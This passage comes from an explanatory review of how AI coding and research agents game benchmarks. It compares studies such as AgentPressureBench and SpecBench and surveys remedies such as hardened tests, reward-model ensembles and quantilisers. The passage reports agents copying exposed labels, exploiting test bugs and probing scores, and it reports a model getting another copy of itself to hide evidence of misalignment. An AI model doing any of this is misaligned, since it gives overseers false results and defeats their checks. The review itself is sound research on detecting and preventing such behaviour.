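In all 1,326 runs, the simulated user was impatient and wrote messages such as "I need a clear score jump next round!!!" Chen and colleagues then varied the user's tone on three of the tasks. They used two GPT models (5.4 and 5.3 Codex) and two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6), with one run for each combination, so each level of pressure had 12 runs:

| User pressure | Runs with an exploit by round 5 | Average round of first exploit | Private performance (rank from 0 to 1) |
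|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 of 12 | 19.67 | 0.92 |
| Medium | 7 of 12 | 8.17 | 0.44 |
| High (the default) | 9 of 12 | 4.08 | 0.33 |
| Hostile, with swearing | 5 of 12 | 12.17 | 0.31 |

The first exploit came at round 19.67 on average under low pressure and at round 4.08 under high pressure. Private performance was best with the polite user, although the paper's text says it peaked at medium pressure. The samples are small. A difference as large as 3 runs against 9 would occur by chance about 4% of the time, and the apparent improvement under hostile pressure could easily be luck.

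The same four models behaved very differently depending on the user's tone, so an exploitation rate depends on the instructions as well as the model. The 30% overall rate might have been much lower with a politer user.

### How both results could be true

Nobody has run both benchmarks on the same set of models. The two studies share only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex, so any explanation of how their results fit together is an interpretation.

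One likely reason the studies conflict is that they measure different things. *SpecBench* mostly measures whether an agent can build a program whose parts work together. AgentPressureBench counts how often an agent uses exposed labels, whatever the effect on private results. On a task about writing out Russian text in full, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the public answers directly and scored 1.00 on the public items and 0.97 on the private ones. An honest run also scored 0.97 on the private items. On a task about locating characters in old Japanese documents, Claude Opus 4.6 used the same kind of shortcut and scored 1.00 on the public items and 0.00 on the private ones. AgentPressureBench counts each as one exploitative run, even though the gap between public and private scores was 3 points in the first and 100 points in the second.

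The two studies also measure capability differently. One uses MMLU, an exam separate from the study's tasks, while AgentPressureBench ranks models by their private results on the same tasks where they could cheat.

Another possible reason is that agents can score higher through honest work on one benchmark than on the other. A *SpecBench* agent can pass every visible test by writing a good program, so a strong model has less need for a shortcut. In AgentPressureBench, honest work rarely produces a perfect score, and the user is never satisfied with less. Even a very good agent runs out of honest improvements, like the greedy search in the earlier example, but it can still use the labels to raise its score.

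Several studies suggest that models cheat more when tasks are harder. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played Wordle and two other puzzles at five levels of difficulty, with two built-in ways to cheat. Most of the models cheated more as the games got harder. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) compared eight models on twenty coding tasks and found that more models tended to try to cheat on the harder tasks. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, models hacked less often on larger datasets, where an honest pattern is easier to learn.

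Any fixed set of tasks is easier for a stronger model, so its hacking rate can fall even if it would still cheat just as often on tasks that were equally hard for it. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld found that Anthropic's more capable reasoning models hacked less, but they could not rule out that hacking had moved to harder tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked at higher rates on problems with ambiguous instructions, which again suggests that the developer matters as well as capability.

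Rates from different studies are hard to compare because the studies define hacking differently. Judges in *BAITBENCH* found hacking in 57.1% of their decisions, but they were told not to count reading the test labels as hacking in itself. An agent could, for example, use the labels to compare candidate models, as long as the submitted solution didn't contain the leaked information. By contrast, Chen and colleagues count tuning a model on the public labels as an exploit.

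### Deliberate shortcuts and blind selection

A search can have a high exploitation rate even if the agent never chooses to cheat. If 1% of an agent's edits happen to contain an exploit and the search always keeps it, 63% of searches will have kept at least one after 100 steps. An agent that deliberately exploits the score in 63% of single attempts would have the same rate. The finished programs alone would not be enough to tell the two agents apart.

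A record of every proposal, including the ones the search rejected, would show how often each agent proposed exploits. Exploits would make up about 1% of the first agent's proposals and 63% of the second's. A researcher could also keep the same agent but select among its proposals at random. If exploits then became much rarer in the finished programs, the original selection rule had been concentrating them.

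In AgentPressureBench, no search strategy chooses between versions. The agent keeps editing the same files, so the exploits come from its own edits. The lookup-table compiler in *SpecBench* resulted from both the agent and the selection rule.

Even when the agent clearly wrote the exploit, it may not have known that the user would object. The default instructions in AgentPressureBench didn't forbid using the public labels and told the agent to focus on the benchmark score. But they also mentioned the hidden evaluation, so the agent had enough information to work out that copied labels would be useless there.

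Changing the rules provides better evidence. Exploitation fell sharply when Chen and colleagues explicitly banned it. In one of these runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 planned to use the public answers, noticed that the instructions prohibited this and dropped the plan. The model could recognise the shortcut as a violation once there was a rule, but it may not have considered the shortcut wrong before. When given a softer instruction to treat the labels as test data, not training data, Claude Opus 4.6 decided not to train on them but then copied them straight into its submission.

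Ordinary work can also look like cheating. In one task in *Coding or Cheating?*, agents had to fix a failed software build. All eight models triggered a warning sign for reward hacking by inspecting the build configuration, which is a normal part of such a repair.

Concealment is stronger evidence that an agent knows its behaviour is unwelcome, since it has little reason to hide a method it considers acceptable. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described concealment by OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The incidents OpenAI had reported included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR warned that if future models showed far fewer such problems, they might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected hacking among very capable models could therefore mean either that they hack less or that they hide it better.

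### A line of agents that hacked less

The *SpecBench* and AgentPressureBench comparisons are between language models that differ in many ways besides capability. Srikanth and colleagues instead kept the language model fixed and improved the program that controls it.

Their system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent edits code for a task and sees only a public score. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's own code. The system runs each new version a on T tasks and grades it by the private scores of the solutions it returns:

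g(a) = (1/T) · Σ (private score of a's solution on task t)

The outer loop keeps a rewrite only if its grade, which is based on private scores the research agent never sees, beats the best so far. It therefore rejects a version that raises only its public scores. Across three runs, about a quarter of the graded rewrites it rejected had a higher public score than the version they were meant to replace, so a loop that selected on the public score would have accepted them.

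In an eight-day run, the outer loop tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The GPU kernel tasks from the previous section had played no part in the selection, and hacking on them declined from the starting version to the final one:

| Agent | Misleading results (of 38) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 21 | 55% |
| Version from step 47 | 15 | 39% |
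| Final version, from step 85 | 12 | 32% |
| The company's human-designed agent | 15 | 39% |

The fall from 21 to 12 is about as large as chance could plausibly produce, and the final version beat the human-designed agent by only three results. The 38 cases may also not be independent, because the same kernel can appear in more than one training program.

Srikanth and colleagues call the decline emergent because the loop never measured hacking. It didn't measure hacking on the kernel tasks, but the grade rewarded private results throughout, so it favoured agents whose public gains were real. A designer would hope for roughly this decline on similar tasks from this grading.

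The decline may also have a simpler explanation, because the final version adds a fixed instruction to every prompt for writing code. It reminds the model that a private test it can't see will score the solution, and that it should prefer robust approaches. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, wording had a large effect on exploitation. Adding the same reminder to the starting version would show how much of the decline it explains, but Srikanth and colleagues do not report trying this and say their results don't identify which rewrites were responsible.

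The hacking rates come from a single line of agents. Two other runs of the system accepted two and four rewrites, but the paper gives no hacking rates for them. Every version of the research agent used Gemini 3 Flash on the kernel tasks, so the study is evidence that better control software can reduce hacking even when the model stays the same. It doesn't show how a more capable model would behave.

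The run also produced a case of apparent honesty. In one task, the private scoring script crashed on all its test cases if any one failed. The final agent includes a patch that prevents this, and Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the evaluation when it could have exploited it. But the repair presumably also raised the agent's grade, and the outer loop keeps whatever raises the grade, so the case doesn't show what the system would do if an honest repair lowered its score.

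### Cheating and the measurement of capability

Comparing capability with cheating requires a reliable measure of capability, and cheating can distort that measure. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. It detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated those attempts:

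| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The way cheating is counted can greatly change a model's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solving three honestly, failing three and cheating on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% (three out of six) if the cheating attempts are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The same tasks are therefore longer than the model's horizon, equal to it or shorter than it, depending on the counting rule.

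METR has few long tasks, which makes the problem worse. Only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to the news site The Decoder, and discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate the model's ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with an ability it hasn't demonstrated. METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It believes, based on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol is not significantly ahead of other leading models in software and research tasks.

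How cheating is scored can also determine whether it appears to rise or fall with capability. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours. With the same cheating record, GPT-5.6 Sol ranks below it if cheating counts as failure and far above it if cheating counts as success. AgentPressureBench has a milder version of this problem, because an agent that copies the labels often gets a poor private score and so appears less capable. A fairer comparison would measure capability on separate tasks where the models had no opportunity to cheat.

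## What slows or prevents the divergence?

A gap between public and private scores can come from exploits, chance, a mismatch between the tests and the goal, or selecting too hard on a roughly correct score. Most remedies address one source and do little about the others. For example, removing every opportunity to cheat would deal with exploits, but the other three could still produce a gap.

### Chance error

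Suppose an agent writes 50 versions of the database, each with a true pass rate of 70% on the kind of query in the hidden tests. The agent never sees those tests, but the designer runs all 90 of them after every step. If the new version has the best hidden score so far, the designer keeps it. Otherwise, the designer goes back to the previous best.

The surviving version is the one that happens to suit those 90 tests. If any two versions differ in correctness on 20% of the tests, the luck specific to each version has a standard deviation of √(0.2/(2 · 90)), or 3.3 percentage points. The best of 50 is about 2.25 standard deviations above average, so the survivor's hidden score averages 77.5%. Consulting the private tests after every step has in effect made them public, so the designer sees a 7.5-point improvement that didn't happen.

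Several precautions would help, by different amounts:

| What the designer does | Average overstatement (points) |
|---|---|
| Picks the best of 50 versions on 90 tests | 7.5 |
| Picks the best of 50 versions on 900 tests | 2.4 |
| Compares only 5 of the versions, on 90 tests | 3.9 |
| Picks the best of 50 on 90 tests, then scores it on fresh tests | 0 |

Of these methods, only larger tests both shrink the error and help the search choose better versions. They also take the most work and computation, since someone has to write them and the search has to run them at every step. In Hu and Tang's self-improvement loops, the gap grew far less with 256 test items than with 16.

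Giving a search less feedback takes fewer resources than some other ways of slowing the divergence. The Ladder and the one-bit feedback in Bertran and colleagues' experiments both limit what a search can learn from its scores. In those experiments, agents given one-bit feedback did as well as agents given full scores. However, coarse feedback may hide small but real improvements.

Coarse feedback also makes one exploit harder. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) describes agents that submitted both possible labels for a hidden example and learned the right one from the change in score. A rounded score would usually hide that change. Other agents ran a method with many random seeds and shared only the best result. Requiring an average over several seeds prevents this but requires more runs.

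A fresh set gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's quality but doesn't make the winner better. If the designer uses the set to choose among five finalists, the winner's score is again too high by about 3.9 points, and an unbiased estimate then requires another fresh set. In the protected *AIRA2* runs, choosing the final submission on untouched data helped only marginally, so the main benefit of a fresh set may be a reliable final score.

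In Srikanth and colleagues' self-improving system, the outer loop used the private scores to choose between rewrites, so those scores also became public in this sense. The GPU kernel tasks were a better check because they played no part in the selection.

An Amazon team used repeated testing to check the winner of a twelve-week search. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that improved a book recommendation system, scored by how often six recommended books included the customer's next purchase. The best model reached 6.90% on its best evaluation date but averaged 6.18% over 11 dates, compared with 3.79% for the version that engineers had tuned by hand. Most of the gain was real, but the best date alone would have put the improvement at 82% instead of 63%.

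### Tests that cover more of the goal

None of these precautions helps if the tests measure the wrong thing. The obvious remedy is to write tests that come closer to what the user needs, and Zhao and colleagues tried this in *SpecBench*. They compared three sets of visible tests while keeping the hidden tests the same:

- The standard set tests one feature at a time.
- The second set adds tests that combine features.
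- The third also adds combinations about as difficult as those in the hidden tests.

When the agent could see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and hardly changed on several other tasks.

The database result is encouraging but rests on only 11 hidden tests. Each is worth about 9 points, so the 26-point fall in the gap corresponds to about three tests. Part of that fall may also have happened without any improvement in the database. For example, if a database passes every single-feature test and 65% of the combination tests, adding an equal number of combination tests to the visible suite lowers its public score from 100% to 82.5%. This halves the gap even though the code is unchanged. The hidden score would measure how much the database itself improved.

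This effect can't explain the compiler result, because harder visible tests would lower the public score and narrow the gap. If the public score had no room to rise, the hidden score must have fallen by at least 25 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the extra tests imposed conflicting requirements on code whose parts depend closely on one another. But gaps on this task ranged from 0 to 99 points in the AIDE searches, so chance may have contributed.

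They conclude that richer tests help an agent that can build the right thing but lacks the signal to guide it. When combinations are very hard to get right, richer tests can make the result worse. Broad testing also had a limited benefit for the compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its developers had thoroughly tested combinations of features in valid programs, and it passed over 97% of the hidden tests of that kind. This testing did not help with invalid programs, which the developers had left out.

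### Extra metrics and human review

A designer can also add metrics for whatever the first one leaves out. Chandran and colleagues did this in a second system, which sorted millions of books into nested groups for browsing. Its main score was

coherence = 0.5 · L1 + 0.3 · L2 + 0.2 · L3

where L1, L2 and L3 measure how similar the books within a group are at the broadest, middle and narrowest levels. The agent found that it could raise this score simply by allowing more groups, since smaller groups contain more similar books. At the deeper levels, many groups ended up with a single book, which makes them useless for browsing.

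The team responded by limiting the number of levels, adding measures of group size and of whether a group kept to one genre, and explaining in the agent's instructions why each measure mattered. People also reviewed the results between runs and caught the problem early, but the agent still never questioned its metric. In 15 runs with more than 150 experiments, no version met the targets for coherence, genre and group size together.

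Chandran and colleagues take this as evidence that the targets inherently conflict. It could also mean that the agent searched in the wrong places, since it could change the model's settings and architecture but not the rest of the pipeline. Either way, the extra metrics helped by exposing the conflict, and a researcher then designed a separate processing step to deal with it. Human direction had mixed effects on coherence. One change of input data lowered the best coherence score from 0.692 to 0.633, and the next raised it to 0.735.

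The report lists "metric fixation" as a problem only for this second system, because the first had a single metric. But the first system could have had the same problem, since with only one metric the team had nothing that could reveal a mismatch. No one had yet checked either system's scores against what customers did.

### Several reward models instead of one

A reward model can give a very high score to an answer unlike anything in its training data. Training several models may expose such answers, because models that give similar scores to familiar answers often give different scores to unfamiliar ones. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine the scores: take the average, the lowest, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. The last two are *pessimistic* because they lower the combined score when the models' scores differ.

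In this invented example, only answer A is good:

| Answer | Three models' scores | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| B (poor) | 0.5, 2.0, 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| C (poor) | 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 |

Between A and B, the average picks the poor answer and both pessimistic rules pick the good one. When C is added, all three rules pick C, because the models make the same mistake and their agreement looks like confidence.

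Shared mistakes also limit what averaging can do. If each of k models has an error variance of b, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ (the Greek letter rho), the variance of the average error is

b · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If the models' errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, using five models reduces the error variance to 0.6b, and adding more can't reduce it below 0.5b. In the earlier normal model with 100 candidates and a = b = 1, one reward model gives a gap of 1.77. Five models would reduce the gap to 0.46 if their errors were independent, but only to 1.19 with ρ = 0.5.

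*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that, in earlier experiments, pessimistic rules for combining reward models' scores can substantially reduce over-optimisation, particularly with noisy labels. Models from different pretraining runs worked better together than models that differed only in their final training, but some failures still appeared in every model in the group. Using different seeds or models therefore doesn't guarantee different errors, especially after an optimiser has searched for answers that all the models overrate.

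*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-n. It draws on a technique that trains one network to imitate another on familiar data and treats a large imitation error as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. The paper proves that this improves on ordinary best-of-n in a simplified mathematical setting, but explicitly does not present that setting as a realistic model of language or rewards.

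Caution in one training stage can also fail to carry over to the next. Developers often train a language model on a fixed dataset first, with a penalty for moving far from the original model, and then continue with live feedback. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports a case in reasoning models where a stronger penalty in the first stage amplified reward hacking in the second, although developers tend to assume it makes the second stage safer. This happened when the hacking came from answers outside the familiar range. The result is about how the language model is trained, not how scores are combined, so it isn't direct evidence against pessimistic ensembles.

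An ensemble multiplies the compute needed for scoring by the number of models. Pessimistic scoring also marks down excellent new solutions along with strange failures, because both are unfamiliar.

### Stopping early

If the designer can't make the score more accurate, they can select on it less. The simplest way is *early stopping*, which means ending the search near the private score's peak or going back to a version from around that point.

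The peak is hard to recognise. With 90 hidden tests and two versions whose results differ on 20% of them, chance alone gives the difference between their scores a standard deviation of 4.7 points. A fall from 78% to 66%, as in the invented database search at the beginning, is probably real. A fall of 4 points could easily be chance, and a designer who stopped there might abandon a search that was still improving. Checking more often finds the peak sooner but also makes the private tests less reliable.

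Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule doesn't require private tests, but it does require an upper bound on how far the proxy is from the true reward, and it often stops the search too soon. A KL budget can also restrain a search, though the right size differs between methods.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed choosing at random among good candidates instead of taking the best. Her paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced ahead of a 2016 workshop, calls such a system a *quantiliser*. It works as follows:

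1. The designer picks a base distribution of candidates that is safe on average, such as the programs an agent normally writes.
2. The system ranks candidates from this distribution by public score.
3. It picks one at random from the top fraction q.

Under this procedure, no candidate can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If p(x) is the base probability of candidate x and c(x) is the harm it does, which is never negative, then

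expected harm ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(x) · c(x)

so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of a random candidate from the base distribution.

If q = 5% and one program in 1,000 destroys data worth $20,000, a random program does $20 of harm on average, and the quantiliser does at most $400. The quantiliser's average harm reaches $400 if every destructive program ranks in the top 5%, because one in 50 of the programs there is then destructive. If destructive programs get the highest scores, a search that takes the top scorer of 1,000 candidates has a 63% chance of picking one, and its expected harm is about $12,600.

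The quantiliser reduces the harm from exploits but gives up some quality when there are none. In the earlier model where one candidate in 1,000 is a mediocre exploit with a perfect score, its pick has an expected quality of 2.03, compared with 1.19 for the top scorer of 1,000. Without exploits, its pick would have an expected quality of 2.06, compared with 3.24 for the top scorer.

The quantiliser also gives stronger protection than a KL budget of the same size. With q = 5%, its KL divergence from the base distribution is log 20, or 3.0 nats. A KL budget limits only an average, so an optimiser could use all 3 nats to raise the share of destructive programs from 0.1% to about 53%. The quantiliser can raise it to at most 2%.

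The guarantee depends on the base distribution being safe on average, and *Embedded Agency* raises the questions of where such a distribution would come from and how to estimate its expected error. It also warns that tightening the selection can seem to improve results while the risk grows, and that failure may then come suddenly. In the exploit example, for instance, going from q = 5% to q = 1% raises expected quality from 2.03 to 2.43, but it also raises the chance of picking an exploit from 2% to 10%, and at q = 0.1% every pick is an exploit.

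The bound also covers only one choice from the base distribution. In an iterative search the limits multiply across rounds, as they do for repeated best-of-n. After 20 rounds with q = 5%, the limit is 20^20, or about 10^26, which offers no protection. A designer could quantilise once, among the finished programs of many separate searches, but would then have to trust what those searches normally produce. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantiliser which modifies itself or builds other agents has no particular reason to keep quantilising.

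### Asking the agent to check itself

The remaining remedies target exploits. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, Zhao and colleagues tested a self-critique step called retrospection. The language model reviews the history of the search, including the code changes and their scores, and judges whether the search is exploiting the benchmark. If it flags an exploit, later prompts include a warning, but the tests and scores stay the same.

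The researchers triggered the review either at random after each step or whenever the public score reached a new record. The table gives the share of runs they classed as reward hacking:

| When the review happens | GPU kernels | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| At each new record | 59.1% | 64.8% |

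Hacking on the kernel tasks fell by 17 to 19 points in two settings and did not fall in the other two. It is hard to see why reviewing 15% of steps should help when reviewing 10% or 20% doesn't. Each kernel figure covers about 390 runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation if the runs are independent, but they share 43 tasks and three models, so they may not be. The setting that worked best on kernels had the worst result on ALE-Bench, though that benchmark has only ten problems.

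A lower hacking rate doesn't necessarily mean better kernels either. A run counts as hacking only if the public score improves, so a review that merely discouraged ambitious changes would also lower the rate. Retrospection requires little beyond the extra calls to the model, but a designer can't reliably use these results to choose a setting for a new task.

### Telling the agent what is forbidden

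An explicit rule worked much better in AgentPressureBench, where agents could read the labels of the public test. Chen and colleagues compared three versions of the instructions on three tasks with four models, for 12 runs each:

| Instructions | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| Default | 12 of 12 (100%) |
| Treat the labels as test data, not as training or tuning data | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Do not use the labels for training, tuning, calibration or direct prediction | 1 of 12 (8.3%) |

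The difference between the first and last rows is far too large to be chance, although one exploit in 12 runs is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to 38%. The softer wording may have had no effect, since a difference of three runs could easily be chance. The four models included the most frequent exploiter in each of the GPT and Claude families, so most users would start from a rate below 100%.

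The rule is very easy to add, but it forbids only one shortcut, and a designer can forbid only the shortcuts they have thought of. It also depends on the agent complying every time. Occasional violations matter more when a search selects among many versions, which AgentPressureBench doesn't do. Suppose a rule cuts the share of edits that contain an exploit from 1% to 0.1%, and the search keeps every exploit it finds. After 100 steps, 10% of searches would contain an exploit, compared with 63% without the rule. After 1,000 steps, 63% would contain one even with the rule.

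Removing an agent's access to the labels prevents it from copying them, whether or not it follows instructions. But the agent then also can't look at individual mistakes, which is often the quickest way to find a real bug.

### Repairing weak tests

Some exploits work because the test itself is easy to fool. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, checked 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks of command-line work and found that AI agents could pass 323 of them (16%) without doing the task. Maintainers usually repair such tests by hand after somebody notices a problem. The researchers automated the repair with three agents:

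1. A hacker tries to pass the test without doing the task.
2. A fixer changes the test to block the method that worked.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly, and the change stays only if the solver passes.

The cycle repeats until the hacker fails three times in a row or the budget runs out. The researchers then attacked the repaired tests with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model than the one they had used in the loop. In some attacks it followed published exploits, and in others it had to find its own:

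| Benchmark | Type of attack | Success before repair | Success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | published exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench | the model's own | 76% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench | published exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench | the model's own | 39% | 17% |

All KernelBench tasks use the same test, so repairing it for one task repairs it for the rest. The researchers measured the result on a single task. Terminal Bench has a different test for each task, and most of the published exploits still worked there.

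The main drawback of stricter tests is that they reject honest work. On Terminal Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%. On KernelBench, the researchers saved effort by replacing the solver with one fixed reference solution. That solution never used the standard way of submitting a kernel, so the fixer blocked the standard way without anyone noticing, and the final test rejected every honest submission. After the researchers had a model relax the two defences responsible, 98% of Gemini's honest submissions passed, and the attacks still failed.

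The repair loop is also an iterative search, and its proxy is whether its own hacker can still exploit the test. In one variation, the hacker couldn't read the test's code and the tasks didn't share repairs. The hacker stopped finding new exploits after two rounds, so the test looked secure, but published exploits still succeeded 52% of the time. Letting the hacker read the code and sharing repairs between tasks closed that gap on KernelBench.

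Some tests can't be fixed. One Terminal Bench task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but from inside the test environment this looks the same as an ordinary deletion. Blocking exploits also doesn't fix a mismatch between what a test measures and the real goal. The repaired kernel test still measures how fast a kernel runs on its own, so a kernel can pass without exploiting the test and still not make training faster.
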